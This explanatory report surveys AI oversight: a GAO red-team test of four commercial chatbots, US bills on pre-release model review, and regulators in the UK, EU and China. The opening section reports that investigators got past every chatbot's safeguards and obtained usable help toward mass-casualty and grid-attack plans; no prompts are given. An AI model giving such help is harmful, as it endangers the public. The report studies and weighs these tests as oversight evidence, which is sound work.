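The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 at Senator Maggie Hassan's request, using ordinary paid accounts and without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November.

Investigators posed as people planning an attack. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario with mass casualties and the other two to a scenario with economic damage through the electricity grid. All four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests, but investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They put together attack plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. After consulting experts and checking what they safely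 could, they judged the plans largely viable. The GAO did not publish its prompts or say which chatbot gave which answers.

One proposed date in the plans did not match any scheduled event, and some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

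Anthropic's more important objection was that nobody tried to plan the same attacks without a chatbot. The test therefore cannot measure uplift. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. OpenAI questioned how much of each plan came from ChatGPT rather than from the investigators. It also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, though nobody outside the company has verified this.

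The result is good evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards on all four products in spring 2026. It is little evidence of how often that would happen or how much the chatbots would improve an attacker's chances. It also shows that Congress can have released models checked without a developer's consent, which CAISI's agreements and the NSA's reviews depend on. The GAO cannot order a developer to fix anything, and it made no recommendations to agencies because it was studying private products. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, plans an AI safety hearing early in the new Congress and is considering stricter testing requirements, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

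### Three bills and the bodies they would empower

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make the NSA's reviews mandatory. Developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. Reviewers would check whether the model posed serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range of risks than the June order's cyber benchmark covers.

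Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a submitted model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. MeriTalk reported that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released if there were too few reviewers to assess it in time.

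The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISSI's role into law, so that a future administration could not simply abolish the centre, and authorise up to $20 million for it. Supporters wanted more, but House spending rules prevented them from offering it. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it new authority. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War department, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety testing.

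Lau and colleagues describe a redraft of Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act that would widen developers' duty to report incidents. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. No other bill discussed here directly addresses recursive self-improvement. Trahan may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

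| | American AI Security Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body empowered | NSA, under rules from the Commerce Department | CAISSI | Lau and colleagues' summary names no agency |
| What it could block | A model's release, during review and until the developer acts on recommendations | Nothing | Weaker state laws; the summary mentions no power to block a release |
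| Status in early December | In two House committees | House Science Committee considered it in June; not law | Trahan is rewriting it |

All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January unless they pass first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, as well as Trump's signature. The AI Security and Innovation Act probably has the best chance, because the administration already does the work that it would make permanent. Only the American AI Security Act would give an agency a clear power to delay a release, a power that the June order avoided granting.

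### Britain's regulators and the missing bill

British ministers have long argued that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it. Three of those regulators matter most to developers.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block mergers and, since April 2025, fine companies for breaches of consumer law without going to court. Its reviews of AI partnerships have had little effect. It spent more than a year reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that Microsoft had not gained enough control for the merger rules to apply. Its newer powers over the largest technology companies look more useful. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets it set rules for Google's AI-written search summaries. The designation did not cover the Gemini chatbot.

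The data protection regulator can demand information, order a company to stop using personal data and impose fines. In October 2023 it threatened to stop Snap from offering its My AI chatbot in Britain because the company had not properly assessed the risks to children. Snap produced a better assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The regulator did not need new AI legislation to act, but the case concerned privacy rather than the underlying model's capabilities.

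Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and children. X restricted the feature within days, under pressure from several governments. The act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so it did not cover every private conversation with a chatbot. Ministers said in February that they would close that gap.

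None of the three can routinely demand a frontier model before its release or test it for dangerous capabilities, so some parliamentarians have pressed for more regulation. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to create a central AI authority, and in December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Ministers have not introduced the frontier AI bill that Labour promised in 2024. Members without government support can embarrass ministers and summon witnesses, but they rarely get enough parliamentary time to pass a law. Prime Minister Burnham's warning in November about a "dangerous tipping point" makes the lack of a bill harder to defend, because the government's own testers have no right of access to the models that worry him.

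### National enforcement in Europe

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. They can demand documents, order changes and take a system off the market. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Much of this work has yet to begin, because the rules on high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

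Data protection authorities have more experience with developers. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the country's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X suspended the practice within days. The case ended in September, when X agreed never to train Grok on posts it had collected from EU users between 7 May and 1 August. The regulator got this result in about a month, without a fine and before the AI Act's duties for model providers took effect. But the agreement did not settle whether developers may train models on public posts in general.

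Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to change ChatGPT before it fined the company. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The service returned with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

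Competition authorities can impose larger fines. In December 2025 the European Commission opened one investigation into whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp and another into Google's use of publishers' content for AI answers. The table shows the maximum fines for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, alongside the AI Office's limit.

| Law | Maximum share of turnover | Maximum fine |
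|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties of general-purpose model providers | 3% | €600 million |
| EU data protection law | 4% | €800 million |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% | €2 billion |
| EU competition law | 10% | €2 billion |

A developer can therefore face a larger maximum fine for unfair competition than for failing to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and competition cases can last many years.

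### China's market regulator and its plans for an AI law

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces China's competition, advertising, consumer and product-quality laws. Under the antimonopoly law it can fine a company up to 10% of its previous year's sales. In 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from using rival shopping sites. The case did not involve AI, but it gives large Chinese developers strong reason to take SAMR seriously.

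SAMR may influence models more through its role in technical standards. It oversees the national standards authority, which in July approved work on the mandatory standard for AI agents. Once a mandatory standard is in force, market regulators can act against products that fail it. The internet regulator still leads on chatbots, so SAMR's main role is likely to be in AI products that companies sell as goods or build into devices.

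The National People's Congress could give these agencies new powers or create a separate AI regulator. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a more general commitment to legislation on AI's healthy development. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law that would create a national AI office and require permits for listed higher-risk uses of AI. The model law has no official status, and the ministries that now share the work have reason to resist a new office.

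The planning ministry's promise in July to speed up work on an AI law suggests that interest has revived. The legislature rarely rejects a bill that the party leadership supports, so the slow part is getting ministries to agree on a draft. The Standing Committee, which passes most laws between the legislature's annual meetings, usually considers a bill three times, often over a year or more. Even if the committee received a draft early in 2027, the law would probably not take effect before 2028.
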